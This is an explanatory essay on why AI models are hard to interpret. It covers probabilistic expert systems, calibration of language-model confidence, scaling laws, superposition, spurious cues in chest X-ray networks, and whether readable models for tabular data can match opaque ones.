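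Experts find the tables easier to fill in than certainty factors, because they can reason from cause to effect. Heckerman notes that doctors prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom, which is a fairly stable fact about the disease. The chance that a patient with the symptom has the disease also depends on how common that disease and the other possible causes are. MYCIN's rules forced experts to make this harder judgment. But a network's tables grow quickly. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs entries for 1,024 combinations unless the designer can assume a simpler pattern.

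### Readable diagrams, surprising answers

People may be able to inspect every arrow and number in a Bayesian network and still not see why it gives a particular answer. A new observation can change probabilities throughout the network, and its effect depends on the other observations.

People handle uncertainty fairly well in small, familiar situations. Henrion and Druzdzel, in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1990), asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold or be allergic to a cat. Most people said that small paw prints on the furniture made a cold less likely, and that the bark of a small dog next door made it more likely again. They hardly used numbers. Some followed the evidence from one event to the next, but more often people made up one or two complete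 stories and compared them. This can go badly wrong if they overlook a likely story.

In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested people on less familiar material. They recruited 124 adults online, most with little or no experience of Bayesian networks, and admitted only those who got at least half the tutorial questions right. The participants then answered questions about two invented networks. In one, a beach visit or a sunscreen might cause a skin condition, and that condition or a genetic mutation might cause peeling skin.

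The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One saw the standard display, with a scale for describing the size of an effect. The second also had written explanations, the third had colours and animations, and the fourth had both. The table gives odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of a correct answer with those of the group that had no explanations. An odds ratio of 10 would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 91%.

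| What the question asked about | Written | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much one observation changes the probability | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How two causes of the same effect interact | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Which paths through the network carry the effect | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These are large gains, but participants could often read the answer straight from the explanation, for example from a statement that a finding "greatly increases" the probability. None of the explanations detectably improved performance on questions where participants had to work out the effect of a new observation themselves. For someone overseeing a system, being able to predict what it will do next is often more useful than knowing what it concluded in one case.

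The networks were also tiny. The skin example has seven yes-or-no variables, and the median participant answered only about half of its questions correctly, even though three of the four groups had explanations. Nyberg and colleagues say their method suits only small networks, because it describes every arrow on a path.

An earlier study, Suermondt and Cooper's *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, used a larger network and people who knew the subject. Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students were each given ten written cases. For each case, they made their own diagnosis and then consulted a 37-variable network that interpreted monitor readings during surgery. In half of the cases, they could also ask a program why the network had reached its conclusion. This gave 65 trials with explanations and 65 without.

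After using the computer, participants added a new wrong diagnosis in seven readings without explanations but only one with them. An anaesthetist who assessed their planned actions judged that their confidence had increased in 31 readings with explanations and 19 without. But Suermondt and Cooper had deliberately chosen cases that the network diagnosed correctly, so anything that made people agree with it would also have made them more accurate. Had the network been wrong, the same explanations might have made people more confident in its answer, a possibility the researchers left for later work. Explanations may also have made people more critical, since participants rated the network as too simple in 24 readings with explanations and 14 without, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

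### What a probability tells an overseer

Uncertainty makes a system's reasoning harder to follow, but hiding it would also deprive people of information. A program that outputs only "give antibiotics" gives the same answer for a borderline baby and a gravely ill one. The newborn calculator's estimates of 0.7 and 3.4 per 1000 let a doctor see the difference in risk and a hospital decide how much risk justifies treatment.

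This depends on the estimates being well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the event happens. Among babies given an estimate of 3 per 1000, about 3 in every 1000 should turn out to be infected. Anyone with enough records can check this without understanding the model, so calibration is useful even for opaque models. Nobody could check a MYCIN certainty factor this directly, because it mixes a change in belief with a measure of danger and so does not predict a frequency.

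Calibration is a limited substitute for understanding. A program that gave every newborn the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help doctors choose whom to treat. Calibration also describes groups, so a doctor cannot use it to tell whether the model has missed something important about one baby. It can also fail when a hospital with a different infection rate uses the model.

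Language models also raise the question of which measure of confidence to trust. Developers can look at the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. Users more often ask the model how confident it is, and it generates a reply as it would any other text. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the assigned probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, but less closely afterwards. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) asked several models to state their confidence, and most of the figures fell between 80% and 100%, far above the models' actual accuracy on many tasks.

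Readers can also misjudge how reliable a model's answers are. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal probabilities helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without numbers, words such as "unlikely" convey uncertainty poorly because people mean widely different things by them. For example, Henrion and Druzdzel mention that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon".

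Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the size of the errors may have changed. As with the newborn calculator, it is sensible to compare a stated confidence with results on similar questions before relying on it.

### The loss that comes before learning

The urn problem arises even without fitting a model to data. Every probability in it is known exactly, but a reader still can't judge the rule about black balls without knowing what was drawn from the urn earlier. Uncertainty by itself removes the ability to check a system one piece at a time. Anyone with enough patience can still repeat the calculation, and an expert who supplied the numbers can still defend them.

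How much transparency is lost depends on the problem, and a learned model may lose less than a handwritten one. The newborn calculator deals with a single yes-or-no question, whether the baby is infected. Staff apply the same multiplier, 0.41, to every baby that looks well. This multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability that an infected baby looks well divided by the probability that an uninfected one does. Horvitz and Heckerman trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who proposed in 1878 that the logarithms of such ratios add up like weights on a scale.

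A fixed multiplier is right only if the baby's appearance is independent of the mother's risk factors, both among infected babies and among uninfected ones. That may not be exactly true, but the evidence could meet this condition when there are only two possibilities. MYCIN's rules, which doctors wrote by hand, had to choose among 120 organisms, and with that many the condition is almost impossible to meet.

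## Why does learning from large datasets produce models that are hard to read?

Fitting the newborn calculator to every birth on record would make its nine parameters more precise but would not lengthen the equation. The uncertainty in a fitted number typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records. A ten-coefficient formula fitted to a billion rows is therefore about 3,000 times as precise as the same formula fitted to a hundred, and just as easy to read.

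Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat interpretability as a property of a model's form, so Newton's law of gravity would be just as easy to understand if the gravitational constant had another value. In their view, learned models differ from traditional scientific ones mainly in size. A large dataset makes larger models worth training, but it does not make a model opaque by itself.

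### Why more data favours larger models

Suppose the risk of a disease rises with age and then levels off at 70. With a hundred records, nobody could distinguish the levelling-off from chance, and a model with an extra parameter for it might fit noise. The levelling-off becomes obvious with a million records, and a model without the extra parameter will continue to mispredict the risk for older patients, however many more records it is trained on.

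Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that models for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition needed more parameters as their training sets grew, though the number of parameters grew more slowly than the data. If parameters had to grow faster than the data, developers could store the dataset instead of training a model. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), put the growth in parameters between the square root of the dataset's size and just short of proportional to it. A hundred times as much data would then call for between 10 and 100 times as many parameters.

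For language models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and described their errors with one formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the part of language that no model could predict. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. With exponents of about a third, each doubling of the text cuts the third term by roughly a fifth and leaves the second unchanged. If a developer keeps adding text without making the model larger, the error approaches a floor that only more parameters can lower.

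The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. If the two exponents are equal, the best split makes the second and third terms equal, which gives

D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

The right-hand side is a constant, so twice as much text calls for twice as many parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives α as about 0.35 and B as about 2.85 times A, which works out to 20 tokens per parameter.

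Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of computing. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had recommended using most of any extra computing to make the model larger. With ten times the computing, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of the same training length for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

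The exact ratio has not held up everywhere. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter worked best for its models, although that ratio also stayed steady as budgets grew. Developers, meanwhile, have gone well above 20, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it is trained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Open-weight models* that training data per active parameter in openly released language models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and mid-2025. By then, recent models were using about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

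The link between data and model size is looser than the formula suggests. According to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the same size of Llama 3 on 15 trillion, more than seven times as many. More data makes a larger model worthwhile, but a developer can still choose to keep the model the same size.

Even the models that developers now call small are far too big for a person to read. At one parameter a second, without breaks, reading a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 250 years. Size alone does not fully explain the difficulty, though, since a telephone directory is also long but easy to understand.

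### Numbers without authors

Unlike MYCIN's rules, the calculator's figure of 0.868 has no author who can defend it. But it multiplies the mother's temperature, so a doctor knows what it refers to and can judge whether it is plausible. By contrast, most parameters in a neural network connect one unnamed unit to another. The network's designers wrote the training procedure, but not the resulting parameters. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

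In an ordinary network, a reader can learn nothing from a unit's position within its layer. The units in a layer can swap places, taking their connections with them, without changing any output. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and the random weights at the start of training help determine which one emerges. Chance may be the best explanation for why the seventh unit, rather than another, does a particular job.

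Some units have a recognisable job. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected text-processing networks by hand and found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Nobody had specified or labelled these units, so people had to work out afterwards what they did, whereas a programmer who writes a program by hand knows what each part is for before running it.

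### Inputs that act together

The earlier example of Mr Holmes's burglar alarm showed that the meaning of one piece of evidence can depend on the others. A learned model can contain a huge number of such interactions. If a model has 30 yes-or-no inputs and each adds or subtracts a fixed amount, it needs 30 numbers and a starting value. But the inputs form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and any of these might have an effect that its members do not have separately. There are 2^30 possible combinations of answers, a little over a billion, and a sufficiently flexible model could treat each one differently.

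The amount of data affects how many of these interactions a model can learn. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations. If all are equally common, a dataset of 1,000 rows contains about one example of each, too few to tell a real pattern from an accident. A billion rows contain nearly a million examples of each. A model can therefore learn complicated patterns from a large dataset that it could not learn from a small one, and a model that uses them is harder to describe.

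Neural networks build interactions from very simple parts. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and outputs zero if the total is negative. Suppose x and y are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a unit computes

max(0, x + y − 1)

Suppose a unit takes two yes-or-no inputs, x and y, and outputs 1 if both are yes and 0 otherwise. When both are yes, changing x to no lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x seems to account for all of it. By the same test, so does y. If y is no, changing x makes no difference. The contribution of x therefore has no single value, even in a unit this simple.

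In a full network, thousands of such outputs feed another layer, which feeds the next. To find out what x does, someone would have to trace its effect through every later unit, and the answer could change whenever another input changed.

### Concepts spread over many units

A network can represent a concept as a pattern across many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Geoffrey Hinton and others pointed this out in the 1980s, and researchers call it a distributed representation. It makes a network much harder to read than if each unit stood for one concept. There is some evidence for distributed representations in brains as well. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the neuron famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

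Larger models may depend even less on single units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2023) switched off one unit that responded to French text. This raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but switching off such a unit in a model with 6.9 billion raised it by only 0.2%. Labelling the larger model's unit "French" would correctly describe when it responds, but would explain little about how the model handles French.

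Superposition is a more specific idea. It means that a network stores more concepts than it has units to put them in. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and two units. Each colour is a direction in a flat plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−0.5, 0.87)

blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a mixture by adding the directions of the colours that are present. It reads how much of a colour is there by multiplying the stored pair by that colour's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If only red is present, the reading for red is 1. The reading for green is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87, or −0.5, and the reading for blue is also −0.5. Green and blue are absent, but their readings aren't zero because their directions overlap with red's. If the network then replaces negative readings with zero, all three readings are correct.

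| Colours present | Stored pair | Readings for red, green and blue | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two colours are present, the network recovers both, but at half their strength. With all three, the directions cancel and white becomes indistinguishable from black. A partial mixture can also be confused with another colour. For example, full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue, a salmon pink, produces the same stored pair as a dark red with no green or blue.

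The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. This is plausible for language, since a sentence about French cooking doesn't mention most other things. An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why training might favour the scheme. One unit stores two concepts, using positive values for one and negative values for the other. If each is independently present 1% of the time, the unit fails only when both are present, which happens once in 10,000 cases. Its average squared error, added over the two concepts, is 0.0002. A unit that stored one concept perfectly and ignored the other would have an error of 0.01, 50 times as large.

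Adding units helps a great deal. For n directions in a space of d dimensions, the worst overlap between any two must be at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

That gives a minimum of 0.5 for three colours in a plane but only 0.03 for 10,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, although a real network may not reach the minimum. A large network could therefore store far more concepts than it has units, with little confusion between them, as long as few are active at once.

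This encoding is harder for a person to read than for the network to use. If the first of the two colour units has a value of −0.5, the colour might be green or blue. The two values together identify the colour, but only to someone who already knows which direction represents each of the three colours. Training doesn't record these directions, so researchers have had to develop separate methods for estimating them.

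### Cues that nobody would name

A person who recovered every concept in a network might still not recognise its reasoning. Jenna Burrell, whose three sources of opacity were described earlier, showed this in 2016 with two small programs.

One of Burrell's examples was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from an 8 would probably mention a horizontal bar, a diagonal stroke or a closed loop. Burrell pointed out that the network adjusts its weights on the pixels until it produces the right digit, without dividing the task into steps such as finding these shapes. The patterns its middle layer learns need not correspond to anything a person would call part of a number.

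Her other example was a spam filter that gave each word a weight and added the weights up. It had no hidden layers or interactions between words, so anyone could print the full list of weights. Some of the heaviest were on ordinary words such as "our" and "click". A person spots a scam from its story, such as a stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of the country, but the filter did not represent the story. Someone reading the list could see exactly what the filter did, but would find no reason to suspect "our" except that it was common in the spam used for training.

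A spam filter can work well with strange cues, but they are risky because a cue may predict the answer only in the data the developers happened to collect.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Without using any information about the lungs, a program could have ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than any from the National Institutes of Health. It would have scored 0.861 on the combined images from those two sources, where guessing would score 0.5.

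The researchers' networks could tell where an image came from almost perfectly. One of them correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 images from the National Institutes of Health and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Part of the evidence was in the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal marker to show left and right. A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both places scored 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

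A drop like that could have other causes, such as different patients or different labelling. The researchers therefore varied how common pneumonia was in the training images from each place. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original two places. When they made it ten times as common in one of them, the network did better on new images from those two places but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network was using the source of the image as a substitute for signs of disease.

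An ordinary test would not have exposed the problem, because images held back from the same hospitals contain the same accidental cue. Training on more images from those hospitals would have made the problem worse. Readable models can pick up misleading patterns too, as a well-known model of pneumonia deaths did with asthma, but a doctor who reads one may notice them. No weight in the X-ray network was labeled "Mount Sinai", so a doctor would have had little chance of finding the cue by reading the weights.

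### How much of this is established

The number of parameters in many models is public, and the arithmetic of interactions is certain. The X-ray study shows by experiment that a network can depend on an accidental feature of its data. Researchers have repeatedly observed that single units respond to several unrelated things, but they disagree about why.

The most popular explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) observed this in very small networks they had trained, where they knew every concept in advance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, concludes from their results that superposition definitely happens in at least some situations. Researchers have also extracted far more concepts from language models than the models have dimensions, which *Representational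 Capacity* (2026) takes as direct evidence that superposition happens there too.

Barez and colleagues more cautiously describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The extraction methods can return readable concepts even from a network that has no superposition, so a long list of concepts is weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that, on several standard tests, extraction tools whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that units can take on mixed meanings even in networks with enough units to give each concept its own.

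The simplest rival explanation is rotation. If two concepts each have their own unit, rotating both concepts' directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both concepts. Single units would then show mixed meanings, as with the three colours, but the two directions would still be perpendicular and would not interfere. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in trained models comes from superposition and how much from rotation or other causes.

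Concepts may not all be directions, either. Some language models seem to arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and altering these circles changes the models' answers to questions about dates. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts are directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

How much a reader can recover depends on why the meanings are mixed. If the only reason is that the directions are rotated, the right axes would separate the meanings completely, with one concept per axis. With three colours in a plane, no two axes can separate them. A reader would have to know all three directions and assume that few colours were present, and would be wrong whenever that assumption failed.

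## Do accurate predictions from tables of data require an opaque model?

Neural networks are hardest to interpret when they work on images and text, where a single pixel or word fragment means little by itself. But many of the decisions that people want explained, such as who gets a loan or a hospital bed, depend on tables with a row for each person and a named column for each recorded fact. Researchers have argued for 25 years about whether a model simple enough for people to understand can predict from such data as accurately as an opaque one.

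### Breiman's case for complexity

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, complained that nearly all statisticians began by assuming that a simple equation had produced their data, and seldom checked how well it predicted new data. If the equation fits badly, he argued, conclusions drawn from it describe the equation rather than the process that produced the data. He wanted to judge models by their errors on data not used to fit them.

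Breiman had seen simple equations fail in his own projects. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for an attempt to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, using seven years of readings of more than 450 variables. Breiman and his colleagues fitted large linear regressions, but these gave too many false alarms and the project failed.

Breiman also knew the value of a model that people could read. He had helped develop decision trees, and he used one to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts. One branch of the tree separated out a district with longer delays. After he showed the tree to the state's judges, he overheard one tell another that he had known the people in that district were dragging their feet.

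But single trees were less accurate than random forests, the method Breiman preferred. A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees, building each one partly at random, and takes a majority vote. He gave single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave forests A+ for prediction but F for interpretability, because it is nearly impossible to work out how 100 trees reached a majority. The table shows the percentage of new cases that each method got wrong in some of his tests.

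| What the model predicted | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Type of glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Printed letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. He advised finding the most accurate model first and trying to understand it afterwards. He pointed out that physicists study cosmology with general relativity even though Newton's equations are easier. He also thought that the more accurate a model is, the more people can trust what it indicates about which variables matter, so a readable model that predicts badly would also be a poor explanation.

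### A scorecard that beat a neural network

In one of several replies the journal printed, Bruce Hoadley drew on his work at Fair, Isaac, an American company that had sold credit scores since the 1960s. The company's scorecards divide each fact about a customer into ranges, give each range a number of points and add up the points. Hoadley had built one from 27 facts, with 162 weights, and found that adding interactions between the facts did not improve it. His scorecard did slightly better on new cases than a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data.

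Hoadley did not claim that this would happen with every dataset. The scorecards also depended on a lot of preparation. In his simplified example, the company's engineers took a customer's last 12 monthly bills and payments and computed facts such as how often in the past six months the customer had been more than two months behind. Each such fact combines many of the original numbers, so part of the complexity moved into named inputs that a bank manager could understand. The company had good reason to do this work, since lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a scorecard before anyone could use it.

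Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac was an exception. He wrote that in credit rating and share prediction, accuracy comes first and interpretability "can be finessed". He described a money management company that predicted share prices with large neural networks. Its researchers fitted simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the trees to clients, which kept the clients happy.

Another statistician, Bradley Efron, warned that people can easily favour a new method without meaning to, by picking examples that suit it or putting less effort into tuning the old one. That risk affects both sides of this argument, because Breiman was testing his own forests and Hoadley his own scorecard.

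### Why a simple model may exist

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) supports Hoadley's position, using Breiman's own observation that very different models often predict about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. A *Rashomon set* is all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. Breiman took the effect as a warning against believing any one equation, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws the more hopeful conclusion that a large Rashomon set probably contains a model that people can read.

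When data are noisy, many models are almost equally good. Noise is variation in the outcome that the inputs cannot explain. Suppose 30% of patients with the same recorded facts return to hospital within a month. The best prediction for each of them is 0.30, because nothing in the records separates the patients who return from those who don't. The average squared error of this prediction is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A simpler model that predicts 0.33 has an error of 0.21 + 0.03² = 0.2109, which is only 0.4% higher. If the records completely determined the outcome, the best model would have no error, and the simpler model's error would come entirely from being wrong by 0.03.

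Noise also makes flexible models less accurate on new patients, because they fit random variation in the training records. Developers therefore have to use less flexible models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

Finally, simple models can often approximate complicated ones. Suppose a wavy curve of risk against age predicts well, and so does every curve within a certain distance of it. Some of those curves will be smoother, and one may be a staircase with four steps.

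This works only if the outcome is noisy enough and the simple kind of model can come close to the complicated kind. Having many good models is not enough. For example, swapping the units within a layer of a neural network gives many versions with identical predictions, but none is easier to read than the others. Someone also has to find the simple model, which can be difficult. What counts as "almost as good" depends on the use, since a difference that a lender ignores might matter in a hospital.

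Breiman's own figures fit the part about noise. The forest barely improved on the tree at predicting diabetes, which eight measurements leave in a lot of doubt, but it removed almost three-quarters of the errors in recognizing printed letters, which are rarely ambiguous. The letter data was also a table, with 16 measurements of each letter, so using a table does not in itself make the trade-off small. The breast cancer result fits less well, because the forest halved the errors on a medical question, although a readable model better than the tree might have closed some of that gap.

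In 2007, Rudin began working on a system to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data, which came from dispatchers' notes and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s, were very noisy. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, the kind of equation behind the newborn calculator. Because power engineers could understand the regression, their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

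### How an additive model works

Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a trade-off partly because the simple models he considered were too simple. In a linear equation, risk must change by the same amount with every year of age. An *additive model* can use a different curve, or a series of steps, for each input. It adds up the inputs' contributions, and a reader can plot each one separately. Hoadley's scorecards and the newborn calculator are both additive models. The calculator's developers chose the general shape of each curve in advance, whereas newer methods learn the shape from data.

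Here is an invented example for a patient with pneumonia.

| Fact | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 |
| Aged 72 | +0.8 |
| Takes 32 breaths a minute | +0.7 |
| Has asthma | −0.3 |
| Total | −1.8 |

The formula from the newborn calculator turns the total into a risk of death of 1 / (1 + e^1.8), or about 14%. Without asthma, the total would be −1.5 and the risk about 18%. A doctor can see exactly how much each fact contributed and can ask why asthma has a minus sign.

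Additive models are weak at capturing interactions between inputs. Suppose two switches control a light, which is on only when they are in different positions. The position of one switch alone doesn't help predict whether the light is on, so a purely additive model can do no better than guess. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used additive method, can include extra contributions for selected pairs of inputs, which solves the problem for two switches but not a similar one with three. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate the data, but remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

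### The asthma rule

The minus sign for asthma comes from a real case, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5, while logistic regression scored 0.77.

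Another group on the project trained a system that produced readable rules from the same records. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew it would be dangerous to act on this rule, because asthma makes pneumonia more serious. But the pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

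A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home without the care that had kept them alive. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern from the same records. The researchers could have tried to correct the network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. They decided it was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression despite its lower score.

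Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, which also included terms for some pairs of inputs, to the pneumonia records. It predicted slightly better than a random forest, so the earlier researchers may not have needed an opaque model to get most of the accuracy they gave up. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, but this time doctors could see each pattern in a graph and remove or change it.

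The case also exposes a problem with measuring the trade-off by an ordinary accuracy test, which can favour the more dangerous version of a model. Removing the asthma term would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit, but it would probably make it slightly less accurate on the old records, because patients with asthma really did survive more often.

Besides reading the model, someone had to know enough medicine to see that the minus sign was wrong, and enough about the hospitals to explain why it was there. Deleting one term may also not be enough if another column, such as a prescription for an inhaler, carries the same information.

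### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They carried out 68,500 runs, searching widely for good settings for each model, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tables of data. An accurate model therefore need not be opaque, though a readable model may not match the best opaque one on every dataset.

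In INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, researchers describe testing models on nearly 100 classification datasets. A more explainable model was no less accurate than an opaque one on almost 70% of the datasets, but it was less accurate on the rest.

How large the loss looks depends on how researchers measure it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains a measure of this sort called completeness:

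completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The same completeness score can correspond to a small or a large increase in errors, as Breiman's results show. Suppose the forest's error is the lowest achievable. Always guessing "no diabetes" would be wrong about 35% of the time, so the single tree's completeness is (35 − 25.3) / (35 − 24.2), or 90%. Guessing letters at random is wrong about 96% of the time, which also gives the tree a completeness of 90%. The tree makes only 5% more errors than the forest on diabetes, but 3.6 times as many on letters.

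The difference in accuracy between opaque and interpretable models also depends on how the predictions will be used. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify houses worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The best opaque model classified 89% of all houses correctly, and the best interpretable one 88%. But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, 85% of the opaque model's choices were correct, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. In a similar test of predicting which Portuguese students would fail, the best opaque and interpretable models tied at 77%.

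The choice among readable models can matter as much as the choice between readable and opaque ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but included no opaque models, so its results do not directly measure the trade-off between readability and accuracy. Explainable Boosting Machines ranked highest at predicting quantities, and linear models were among the weakest, especially where the true relationship was far from a straight line. Most of the methods performed so similarly at choosing between two classes that no clear ranking emerged.

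The better methods also had weaknesses. Explainable Boosting Machines did worse on datasets with many columns. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed worse relative to other methods as the number of records grew. Billa and colleagues suspect that its strong bias towards short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. This explanation fits the general tendency for more data to favour larger models.

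Billa and colleagues found that decision trees built by searching for the best small tree overall were smaller, and therefore easier to read, than ordinary trees, but no more accurate. They also took about 100 times as long to train. This counts against part of Rudin's argument. She says that Breiman underrated decision trees because his method chose one question at a time, whereas modern computers can search for the best small tree.

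### Pretrained models for tables

Rudin wrote in 2025 that huge neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems, and could not. Since then, a new kind of network has achieved the best results on standard tests with tables. Developers train it in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. A hospital can then give it past records with known outcomes and a new patient's details, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without any change to its parameters.

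External data therefore enters such a system twice, as practice tables during training and as real records while it runs. The network's parameters are the same for pneumonia, house prices and credit, so the hospital never gets an equation fitted to its own patients.

The main test is TabArena, whose creators selected its 51 datasets from 1,053 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In June 2025, conventional neural networks and boosted trees, which add many small trees together, held the top places. By September 2026, a pretrained model from the company Prior Labs ranked first of 89 methods, according to the company's own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The rest of the top ten were pretrained models or automated systems that tune and combine many models. The leading version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the best conventional model in 96% of comparisons. Progress has been quick enough that a pretrained model from October,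 described in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), scored well above the 2025 leader but ranked only 11th of 99.

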